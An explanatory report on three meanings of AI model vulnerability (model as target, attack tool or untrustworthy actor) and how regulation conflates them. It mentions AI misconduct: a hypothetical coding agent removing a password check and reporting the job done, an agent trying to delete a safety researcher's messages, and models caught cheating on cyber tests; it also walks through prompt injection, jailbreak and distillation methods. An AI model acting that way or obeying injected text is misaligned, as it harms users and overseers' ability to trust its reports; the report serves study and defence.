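# Three Meanings of AI Model Vulnerability and How Oversight Rules Confuse Them

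## What "vulnerability" means, and the three ways it is applied to AI models

In computer security, a vulnerability is a weakness in a program that an attacker can exploit. Officials and researchers now also apply the word to artificial intelligence (AI) models, in three senses. It can mean that outsiders can steal a model or make it break its rules, that criminals can use the model to break into other people's computers, or that the model does harm nobody asked it to do. Each problem needs its own tests and remedies, so a law that confuses them may require work that does not reduce the danger.

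### How computer security uses the word

Specialists use a few terms to describe an attack. An asset is anything of value, such as data, equipment or a reputation. *Explore Terms*, a glossary from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an attacker as a party that intends to compromise an information system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists several definitions of *weakness*, the plainest of which is a "defect or characteristic that may lead to undesirable behavior". An exploit is the input or program that the attacker uses to take advantage of the weakness. Suppose a web shop stores card numbers, and its search box passes whatever a visitor types straight to the database. The card numbers are the asset, the unchecked search box is the weakness, and a database command that a thief types in place of a product name is the exploit.

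The industry keeps a shared catalogue of flaws, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), because different people often find the same flaw and describe it differently. Organisations authorised by the programme, many of them software suppliers, give each flaw a number and publish a short record of it. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a flaw qualifies if someone can exploit it to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, for example by reading secrets, altering data or putting a service out of action.

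A CVE number only identifies a flaw. Ray Carney of the security firm Tenable told a forum in July 2026 that a record establishes that a flaw exists, but an organisation still has to work out whether to fix that one first, according to notes from the CVE Program (2026). The industry rates severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which is maintained by the non-profit FIRST and runs from 0 to 10, with 9 and above counting as critical. *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page on the US government's National Vulnerability Database, warns that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". The database's staff, who add scores to CVE records, rate a flaw's innate characteristics and leave out how much a particular organisation depends on the software. If a supplier discloses no details, they assume the worst and enter a 10.

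Official definitions differ on whether a vulnerability requires an attacker. The CVE Program's definition requires a flaw that somebody can exploit. NIST's glossary entry for *vulnerability* collects more than a dozen definitions from publications by NIST and other agencies, and in several of them an event may "accidentally trigger" the weakness without an attacker. One is simply "the inability to withstand adversity". An official who calls an erratic AI model vulnerable and a security engineer who objects can therefore both cite a government definition.

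### What is different about a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model on a vast body of text to predict the next word, then tuning it on a smaller set of examples to make it useful (Rescorla, 2026, *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*). The tuning also teaches the model to refuse certain requests, which is one kind of safeguard. Another is a filter, a separate program that screens the model's inputs or outputs.

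A model becomes an agent when a surrounding program gives it tools, such as access to files or email. The model still only produces text. When that text is a request for a tool, the program runs the tool and feeds the result back to the model. This cycle repeats until the task is done, often with no notice to the user along the way.

It also matters who holds the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps them secret and lets customers send requests to its own machines. The developer of an open model publishes them, which can't be undone, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy. They can leave out the filters and, as Rescorla notes, can retrain the model to drop its refusals with little loss of ability.

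The deeper difference from ordinary software is that a model's behaviour comes from training, not from rules that programmers write. When a conventional program fails, its programmers can usually find the lines at fault, but a model may have no such line to correct. Its own designers also cannot reliably predict what it will do with new input.

### Target, attack tool, untrustworthy model

The three meanings differ in the model's role in the harm. The model is a *target* when an outsider makes it break its rules, takes over its behaviour, or steals it or its data. It is an *attack tool* when a person uses its abilities to attack someone else's systems. It is *untrustworthy* when it does harm that neither its developer nor its user asked for, even without an outside attacker.

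| Role of the model | Who acts | Where the weakness lies | Who is harmed | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | An outsider | In the model, its safeguards or the software around it | The developer, the user, or people whose data the model can reach | The developer and the firm that deploys the model |
| Attack tool | A person using the model | In the system under attack | The owner and users of that system | Whoever maintains that system; the developer of a closed model can restrict access |
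| Untrustworthy model | The model, with nobody attacking | In what the model learned, and in the permissions it holds | The user, the developer or bystanders | The developer, by retraining; the deploying firm, by cutting permissions |

A single product can be an example for every row of the table. For instance, a payments company might give a coding assistant, an agent built on a closed model, access to its private code.

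The assistant reads the documentation of a free software library, where a stranger has hidden an instruction. The assistant obeys it and sends part of the company's code to the stranger. This is prompt injection, and the model is a target. Rescorla traces the problem to the model receiving the user's instructions and outside material as a single stream of input, with markers that do not reliably separate them. The old vocabulary fits well enough, with the code as the asset, the mixing of instructions and data as the weakness, and the hidden text as the exploit. The company can limit what the assistant may send out, and the developer can train the model to resist such text, but nobody yet knows how to stop prompt injection entirely.

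Meanwhile, a criminal opens an account with the same assistant and has it search for flaws in a program that another firm sells to shipping lines. The assistant finds one, and the criminal uses it to break into the shipping lines' systems. Here the model is an attack tool, though it may have done only what it does for any programmer who wants code checked. A CVE record would name the shipping program and a CVSS score would rate its flaw, but neither would describe the assistant. The assistant's developer can close the account, but the criminal can switch to an open model, and the lasting fix is a patch from the firm that sells the program. Banning the ability outright would also hurt defenders, who rely on it too. Rescorla cites Mozilla's report that Anthropic's Mythos model found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*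 is a six-month trial for AI companies that find flaws in other firms' products. One condition is that humans validate the findings.

Suppose a programmer at the payments company asks the assistant to speed up the login page, and this time nobody has hidden an instruction. The assistant makes the page faster by removing a password check, then reports the job done. The company now has an ordinary software vulnerability in its product, which it can patch in an afternoon. But the patch doesn't change the assistant, which may do the same thing again. The model may have made a mistake, pursued aims or used means that nobody intended (misalignment), or covertly undermined the work (sabotage), and the altered code alone may not be enough to tell which. Rescorla mentions a real failure of this kind, in which an agent tried to delete all the messages of a Meta employee who worked on AI safety and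 alignment.

### What the flaw catalogue can hold

The CVE Program forbids its numbering organisations to decide a case solely because the technology is AI. They must apply the ordinary definition of a vulnerability, which gives uneven results for AI models. The organisations should not, as a rule, count a way around an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability, which on a plain reading would exclude many prompts that get past a model's filters. They also must not count general-purpose malicious code. A model is not malicious code, but by the same reasoning a tool used to attack one is not itself a vulnerability. They may count a product that someone has altered to make it malicious, which would include a model with a deliberately planted fault but not one whose fault arose in ordinary training.

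OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy* (2025) is a small example of the confusion. Under the policy, OpenAI assigns CVE numbers to certain security vulnerabilities in software it distributes. The policy excludes "AI model safety vulnerabilities", including jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should block) and hallucinations, and sends reports of those to a separate channel. Separating the two groups is sensible, but because both are called vulnerabilities, a reader who sees only that word cannot tell which OpenAI means.

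The chipmaker NVIDIA goes further. Its *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a CVE should track a discrete weakness that somebody can fix, whereas models as a class are susceptible to hostile input, so a record for each model would repeat the same warning without telling anyone what to install. It allows one possible exception, for weights that an attacker has deliberately poisoned in training. NVIDIA has a stake in the answer because it supplies AI models itself, but the CVE Board (2025) also heard from its own AI working group that most issues arise in the applications of models and not in the models themselves. The argument is persuasive about record-keeping but weaker as an account of where the problems originate. An application can restrict what a hijacked model is able to do, but, as Rescorla points out, that cannot stop a hidden instruction from slanting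 the model's answer, such as its verdict on a paper under review.

### Why "safety" and "security" do not settle it

Many writers would divide the subject into safety and security. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) formally define AI safety as a system's ability to "avoid causing unintended harmful outcomes", even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. They define AI security as its ability to "remain resilient against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations", so that confidentiality, integrity and availability are preserved. They illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, reveals accidental damage. But an attacker can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match, so detecting deliberate changes requires a code that depends on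 a secret key.

The analogy fits the target and the untrustworthy model well, but the criminal with the shipping program is harder to place. Lin and colleagues treat misuse as a safety problem when a user relies on a model's mistaken medical advice, and as a security problem when an attacker forces a model past its filters to produce malicious code. If the criminal uses an open model that has no filters, nobody has attacked the model's data, algorithms or operations, so the case falls outside their definition of security, even though they list preventing intentional misuse among the aims of security for chatbots. The harm is not unintended in any ordinary sense either, since the criminal intended it.

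Rescorla classes a problem as security if anyone involved is malicious and as safety if no one is. This test readily classes the criminal as a security problem, but it puts the stranger with the hidden instruction in the same category, although the criminal exploits the shipping program and the stranger exploits the assistant. Rescorla subdivides security by whether the malice comes from users, model providers, or outside systems and data. Yet the users' group still includes both a person who copies a closed model by collecting its answers, for whom the model is a target, and a person who has it write malware. Rescorla also concedes that the line between safety and security is not always clear, because models sometimes refuse innocent requests, and a user who rewords one to get past the refusal may not know that there was a limit to respect.

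Both schemes sort failures by intent, which is useful to a prosecutor. But knowing whether the weakness is in the model or in somebody else's software is more useful for finding the person who can fix it. Rescorla in effect sets intent aside for agents, and advises treating the model as if it were as malicious as possible and limiting what it can do. That is sound advice for the payments company, against both the hidden instruction and the missing password check, but it doesn't protect the shipping lines.

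One case also doesn't fit neatly into the three categories. A developer might tune a coding model to write insecure code only for particular customers. To those customers, the model looks just like an untrustworthy one, and malice is hard to prove because all models make mistakes. But the developer caused the harm deliberately, so the customers need a different supplier rather than a model retrained by the same developer.

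The preliminary draft of NIST's Cyber AI Profile has three focus areas that are easy to confuse with the three meanings used here. They are securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and thwarting AI-enabled attacks. Securing AI systems corresponds to the model as target, and thwarting AI-enabled attacks corresponds to the model as attack tool. Cyber defence is a use of AI, not a kind of failure, and none of the areas is named for a model that does harm unprompted.

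### Conflation, omission and bundling

Rules can mishandle the three meanings in more than one way, and an invented rule for each shows the difference.

Conflation means using a finding about one kind of vulnerability to trigger a test, duty or remedy that fits another. Suppose a regulator requires any model that testers have jailbroken to pass a sabotage test before it goes back on sale. The jailbreak showed that an outsider can use prompts to get around the model's safeguards, but the sabotage test measures what the model does when no outsider is manipulating it. The model could therefore pass the test and still be just as easy to jailbreak.

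Omission means that a rule covers only one or two of the three meanings. A statute on "AI model vulnerabilities" might require developers to test only for prompt injection and theft of the weights. The developer of the assistant that removed the password check would comply by running those two tests. A narrow rule like this does little harm if another law covers what it leaves out.

Bundling means knowingly putting several meanings under one heading or deadline. A legislature might require developers to tell a single office within three days if someone steals a model's weights, a criminal uses the model in a serious attack, or the model does grave damage unprompted. Each event would have its own form, so the rule would not confuse them, and a shared deadline may be easier to follow than three different ones. The risk is that the office could later respond to all three kinds of report with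 the same order.

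## Models as targets: jailbreaks, prompt injection and theft

An outsider who attacks a model usually wants a forbidden answer, control of an agent, or the model itself. Some attackers tamper with the training data, but most attack after training. Their attacks work because the developer made a false assumption.

### Jailbreaks

A model is jailbroken by its own user, who asks for something the developer has blocked but disguises the request with role-play, an encoding or some other form that was rare in the model's training data. The developer assumed that a model trained to refuse the plain request would also refuse the disguised one. If it doesn't, the user gets the answer the safeguards were meant to block.

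ARI's *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, a briefing from a US policy group, explains the failure with a simpler model that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. In training, the model learns a statistical boundary, with pointed ears and slit pupils on one side and floppy ears and round pupils on the other. An attacker can alter a picture so that it crosses the boundary without a person noticing anything odd. Researchers have similarly put a few stickers on a stop sign so that a self-driving car's vision system could fail to recognise it. A language model's refusals depend on the same sort of boundary, drawn through a far larger space of possible inputs. Developers can move the boundary by retraining the model on known attacks, but no training set covers every way of asking for something the model should refuse.

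A narrow jailbreak works for a single request or a small group of them, while a universal one works across a wide range. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe for repeatedly getting harmful and accurate information. His team concentrates on universal jailbreaks because a harmful project usually takes many exchanges with the model. Narrow jailbreaks can still matter. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite an alleged narrow jailbreak for hacking that led the US government to shut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch.

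### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, the attacker is a stranger to the user, like the one who hid an instruction in the software library's documentation. An email or a web page can also carry such an instruction. The user wrongly assumes that the agent will treat whatever it reads as information and not as an order. What the attacker gains depends on what the agent is allowed to do. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that tests AI models, calls the attack "agent hijacking". CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* gives stealing a user's data and running malicious code as examples of the damage.

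Prompt injection often makes an agent take an action that no safeguard would block. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that checks a user's inbox for urgent messages. A hidden instruction makes the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Email agents routinely mark messages as read, so a filter that looks for malware or weapons recipes would miss this. The user sees a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline. Even if there is a log of the agent's actions, it is usually too long for anyone to check.

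### Theft of the weights

Stealing a closed model's weights takes an ordinary break-in or a leak by an insider, and the thief need not send the model any input. The theft violates the developer's assumption that its machines and staff would keep a file secret. According to Rescorla, training a model costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, while running it is comparatively cheap, so a thief avoids most of the expense. The thief can also run the copy without the developer's filters, and the developer can't stop this by closing an account. The usual vocabulary of computer security fits this case well. If the thief got in through a flaw in a server program, the flaw may deserve a CVE number, and a patch will fix it.

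### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also copy much of a model's ability without access to its weights by using distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers legitimately distill their own models to make smaller versions. It is an attack when someone distills another developer's model against the terms of service. Any single question may look like a normal customer's, so a developer that judges requests one at a time can miss the attack.

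In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of running distillation campaigns against its Claude models. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) puts the total at more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), describes how the six developers spread their requests over cloud providers, resellers and proxy services so that no single company saw the whole pattern.

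Some model extraction campaigns seek a model's hidden reasoning as well as its answers. This reasoning, the working a model produces before it replies, is especially useful for training a copy. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (2026) reports an operation, first seen in early July, that manipulated the company's models into reproducing it. The operators used something close to a jailbreak, with input that got the model to reveal what its developer had told it to withhold. They did not break any encryption or get into a database.

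Developers report large gains against copying. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests a fall of around 90 to 99% in the data that distillers harvest. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), says that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic measured the volume of data harvested and OpenAI measured the success rate of attempts, so the figures don't show whose defence is better. Both companies have a commercial interest in preventing copying, though Anthropic also argues that copying is a safety problem because whoever copies a model's abilities need not build equally strong safeguards.

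### Why a jailbreak is not an ordinary bug

Developers can't fix a jailbreak the way they would fix the web shop's search box, because a model has no faulty line of code to correct. They can retrain the model or add the attack to a filter, but this may stop only that exact prompt and not similar ones. Companies patch widely shared prompts, so when Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested models for the non-profit FAR.AI in *AI Security Leaderboard*, they mostly wrote new prompts based on the ideas behind published attacks.

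Google has argued that such a fix takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and FAR.AI's head, Gleave, reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. FAR.AI's results partly support them, because some companies' systems resist attacks that still work on others. But blocking a class is still a matter of degree, and a developer can rarely say that a jailbreak is closed in the way a patched flaw in a search box is.

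Many models also answer the same input differently each time, so a single failed attempt proves little. To measure how often models complied with harmful requests without any jailbreak, Timm and colleagues put each request to each model ten times and counted it as answered if at least one reply gave real help. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that had succeeded once often failed when rerun on the same model.

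Finally, one attack method can work on several companies' models. Rival programs seldom have the same bug unless they share code, but Dziemian and colleagues found shared weaknesses in models that different firms had trained. They took 2,679 successful prompt injections from a public competition and tried them on 15 models. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the contest, succeeded between 44 and 81% of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, a much less resistant model, worked on Opus 4.5. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of 41 scenarios and against nine models. The models probably share weaknesses because they all learn to follow instructions in similar ways. Contestants could also reuse a trick on several models, which may make the overlap look larger than it is.

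### Testing by attack

Nobody can find a model's faults by inspecting its weights, so testers have to attack the model and see what happens, which is called adversarial testing or red teaming. A fixed list of attacks becomes less useful over time, because developers learn to block those attacks while real attackers switch to others. CAISI therefore favours contests in which skilled people invent new ones. Outside testers are also useful because, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, a developer that advertises how well its model withstands attacks has an incentive to play down successful ones.

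Before they start, testers need to define the attacker's goal and knowledge. The competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed set a precise goal in each scenario. The agent had an ordinary task, and contestants could insert text at one point in the material it read. To win, they had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, hide this from the user. A program checked whether the agent took the action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final reply showed any sign of the attack.

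In the contest, 464 people made 271,588 attempts to hijack 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. Every model was hijacked at least some of the time, from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attempts succeeded more often against agents that called tools such as shopping or home-automation services (4.82%) than against those that operated a screen (3.13%) or wrote code (2.51%). More capable models were not reliably safer. Models' scores on a hard science test correlated only weakly with their resistance, and chance could explain the correlation.

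The 0.5% figure is a share of attempts, and the share of scenarios is much higher. Contestants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, or 35%, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. A company that wants to know whether a persistent attacker will eventually succeed would learn more from the share of scenarios. The share of attempts is better for comparing models, though only roughly, because contestants chose their own targets and varied in skill.

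The attackers could read the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to trigger, advantages a stranger writing a malicious email normally would not have. But they were limited to one turn, so the contest did not cover attackers who adapt to the agent's replies. The models date from 2025, and most ran with their extended reasoning switched off, so this ranking is no longer a sound basis for choosing a product. Gray Swan, which runs the contest, has repeated it several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

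The success rate of attacks can depend heavily on how many messages the attacker may send. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compares attacks made in one message with attacks spread over a conversation. With the longer attacks, the success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and from 18.10% to 73.35% against Google's Gemini 3 Pro. It fell for some other models. A rule that caps the success rate would therefore have to specify the test in detail, or a developer could comply by choosing a test on which its model does well.

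### Measuring effort

A success rate doesn't show how much time, effort or money an attack took. Testers can record hours, attempts or money, and FAR.AI's July 2026 study goes furthest in measuring money. Timm and colleagues gathered 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, largely from papers, code repositories and online forums, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations, and another 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together, on the then-flagship models of four companies.

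The team used 360 harmful requests across five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half asked for specific technical content and half were plainly malicious. To save money, the team first tried each combination on eight requests per field and dropped it unless it worked on at least half. Those that passed were tried on 24 more under the same rule, and those that passed again were tried on the full set of 72 per field. A combination counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one field.

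| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $102 to $206, except biology |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $307 to $581, except biology |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 in every field |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 in every field |

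Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one field. The expert and the random search did well and badly in the same fields, so expertise mostly improved attacks on weaknesses that the random search had already found. Grok and Gemini resisted attacks poorly except in biology, where no combination was universal against any of the four models.

The study contains two cost measures that are easy to mix up. The headline figures, $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, are averages: what the team spent on random search, divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. But an attacker needs only one. The estimates in the table are for somebody who works through the combinations in random order and stops at the first that proves reliable:

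cost ≈ price per attempt × combinations tried before one works × attempts per combination

The calculation counts each near-duplicate as less than a full success, because variants of one trick are not separate methods of attack. It also assumes a quick screen on eight requests, then a check on about a hundred for anything that passes. Without the screen, the estimates for Gemini rise to between $1,900 and $6,200. The order of the models stayed the same when Timm and colleagues varied these settings, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar estimates. The estimates also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

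The two clean results do not rule out a working combination. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than about three in 1,000 do. Among 100 million combinations, that could still mean up to 300,000 working ones. The $14,200 figure comes from the same reasoning and is a lower bound on the cost of finding one, if any exists. The automatic scorer probably also undercounts jailbreaks. When FAR.AI's staff labelled 600 replies by hand, they found that it had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless replies.

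More importantly, FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, in which a program revises its prompt after each reply. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), which covers 7,826 harmful requests, reports that most of the attacks that still succeed against these two models are adaptive, while fixed disguises hardly work any more. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models with a clean result, to help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI therefore calls the ranking "a floor, not a clean bill of health" in its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

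Anthropic's defences have been through a similar cycle. The US think tank CNAS (2026) cites a January 2026 result in which red-teamers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, although they found narrower ones. The next month, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Effort figures like these are worth publishing, but they only measure resistance to the methods available at the time.

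### Testing again after a fix

A fix may miss variants of an attack, so testers should try again after it is made. In 2025 CAISI and UK AISI each did this kind of work with OpenAI, in parallel projects with different aims. OpenAI described the projects in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), and it had an obvious interest in how they were portrayed.

CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites for its user, and found two security flaws. They looked useless to an attacker at first because other protections stood in the way, but the team then combined them with an attack that hijacked the model. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Blocking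 any one step stops the whole attack, so the quick fix doesn't mean that the model had become immune to hijacking.

Starting in May 2025, UK AISI testers spent months looking for universal jailbreaks of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the testers attacked them again. The testers filed more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product's configuration, and others led it to retrain the classifiers that detect dangerous content.

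OpenAI gave the testers unreleased prototypes, versions of the model without some of its guardrails, and a view of its monitoring system's reasoning, none of which a criminal would get. It also turned off the bans that would normally close suspicious accounts. Such access helps testers find weaknesses faster, but it makes their successes a poor guide to how easily an outsider could do the same. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak took sophisticated methods. It also set off so many warnings that an ordinary user would probably have been banned first, which a count of successful prompts alone would not show.

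Both institutes also tested successive versions of Anthropic's filters before and after release, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. The law firm Burges Salmon says in a summary that the findings, which included universal jailbreaks and disguised text, led Anthropic to change the system's design as well as individual filters.

### What a success rate leaves out

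None of these figures measures how dangerous the unlocked ability is. Timm and colleagues checked whether a reply was specific and relevant, but not whether it was correct or how much it would help an attacker. Earlier research had found that jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, but newer work they cite suggests that this effect disappears as models become more capable, so developers can't rely on it. A strong model that complies with one malware request in a thousand may be more dangerous than a weak one that complies with all of them, because the weak model's programs may not run. To tell the two apart, testers have to measure cyber uplift, which is how much more an attacker can achieve with the model than with the best other tools.

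The tests also don't measure how a model behaves when nobody is attacking it. Every attempt in the prompt-injection contest contained a hostile instruction, and every request in FAR.AI's set was harmful. The payments company's assistant removed a password check while carrying out a harmless request to speed up a login page, and it could have done this even if it had resisted every attack in both studies.

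## Models as attack tools: measuring cyber uplift

When the criminal used the coding assistant against the shipping lines, the weakness was in somebody else's software, and the assistant may have worked as its developer intended. To judge how dangerous the assistant is as an attack tool, testers need to estimate how much more a criminal can do with it than without it.

### Uplift and its moving baseline

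Cyber uplift is the difference between two probabilities:

uplift = chance of success with the model − chance of success with the best available alternative

The alternative to the model being tested might be published exploit code, another company's model or a scanner that checks for known flaws. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a moderately skilled criminal has a month to break into one shipping line.

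| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success with model A | 40% | 40% |
| Chance with the best alternative | 10% (scanners and an older open model) | 40% (a new open model) |
| Uplift from model A | 30 percentage points | 0 |

Model A is the same in both years, and the shipping line is no safer in the second, since the criminal still has a 40% chance of breaking in. Keeping model A from the criminal would cut that chance to 10% in the first year, but it would be pointless in the second because the criminal would switch to the open model.

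In its draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, Anthropic makes the same point using Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would rate as serious. The same jailbreak would rate zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

Uplift is a risky basis for release decisions because the baseline moves. If four developers in turn each release a model that raises the criminal's chance by 10 points over the previous one, each can truthfully report a small uplift, even though together they have raised the chance from 10% to 50%. To notice this, a regulator has to track the first term of the formula as well as the difference.

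The formula also covers only one attempt by one attacker. A model does more harm if it lets the criminal try fifty companies with the effort of trying one, even if the chance of success at each company stays the same. It also does more harm if it draws in people who could not have tried before. Uplift also differs between attackers, because an intelligence agency with its own experts starts from a high baseline, while a novice starts near zero.

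### Capability benchmarks

A capability benchmark is a set of tasks whose results software can check. Testers give the model a vulnerable program, some tools and a limit on time or cost. The checking software then records whether the model found the flaw or produced a working exploit. The tasks stay the same, so testers can compare many models cheaply.

Some of these tests are now too easy for the best models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can develop exploits for real flaws. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored only 39.0% on a new version that used flaws from the previous three months. Part of the gap may come from training data, which can include write-ups of older flaws.

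To avoid testing models on old flaws, the security firm Irregular has them attack current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a test it ran with OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 such challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. On the challenges graded "hard", GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 39%, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top grade, "elite". GPT-6 Astra also found several zero-days, flaws that the software's maintainers do not yet know about. One, in a widely deployed database, would let an attacker run commands on the server. Another, in a common browser, was less serious because the test had switched off the barrier that normally confines hostile code.

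Irregular also used smaller tasks to test individual skills. GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time at attacking simulated networks and at finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% of the time at evasion, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Evasion may matter most against a company that watches its network closely.

Benchmarks can also measure how long a task a model can complete, where length is the time human experts need for it. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time about twice as long. The 80% task length for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, was 16 minutes. UK AISI says its estimates understate what the best models can do because it capped how much text each model could produce per task.

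Benchmarks supply only the first term of the uplift formula, and they measure it for a model working alone rather than for an attacker using the model. Testers also have to check how a model got its answer, because UK AISI has caught models trying to cheat in cyber tests. Its monitor for cheating may miss some cases.

### Simulated networks

A real break-in takes many steps, and one failure can end it. Testers use a cyber range to see whether a model can complete all the steps. They build a small network of computers, start the model on a machine with access to that network, set a goal and let the model work without help. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company with a deliberately planted route in. UK AISI then built Zero Energy, a much harder range with stronger defences and no planted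 route.

UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the most striking cyber result so far for any model. The two OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy range the first time UK AISI used it. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Besides applying known techniques, the Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline were the fastest run. Twelve runs is a small sample, so we can be 95% confident only that GPT-6.2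 Astra's true success rate is above about 78%.

The measured uplift also depends on the baseline. GPT-6 Astra raised the observed success rate on this network to 100%, from zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July. GPT-6.2 Astra did not improve on GPT-6 Astra's success rate, but it cut the time and cost by more than half. These comparisons are between models working alone. Zorz (2026) points out in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that UK AISI did not measure how much either Astra model would help a human attacker.

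Zorz lists several other limits. The network had automated protection but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. It was small and had no real users or cloud services, which most companies rely on. UK AISI had to turn off one of Windows' built-in defences for technical reasons. A setup mistake also let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could skip the outer machines. The result is therefore better evidence that the models can move through a network than that they can get into one.

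UK AISI says the result supports OpenAI's decision to put GPT-6.2 Astra in its highest risk category, Critical. Under OpenAI's definition, a model qualifies if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy is evidence of the second ability. Irregular's test, which covered the slightly older GPT-6 Astra, gives little evidence of the first, because no attack on a fully hardened target succeeded.

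UK AISI has not yet published Zero Energy results for other companies' models. Anthropic's own tests suggest that its models are also improving. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model matched or beat Mythos 5 across the company's cyber tests and had the strongest overall cyber ability of any model Anthropic had released by September.

### Why testers switch the safeguards off

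UK AISI ran the Zero Energy models without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products. This is normal for capability tests. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes its usual test conditions as "deliberately permissive", with some safety filters disabled. If a model refuses a task, the tester can't tell whether the model could have done it. And a safeguard that holds during the test may fail later if somebody finds a jailbreak or steals the weights. A developer needs to know what the model could do if its safeguards failed before deciding how strong they should be.

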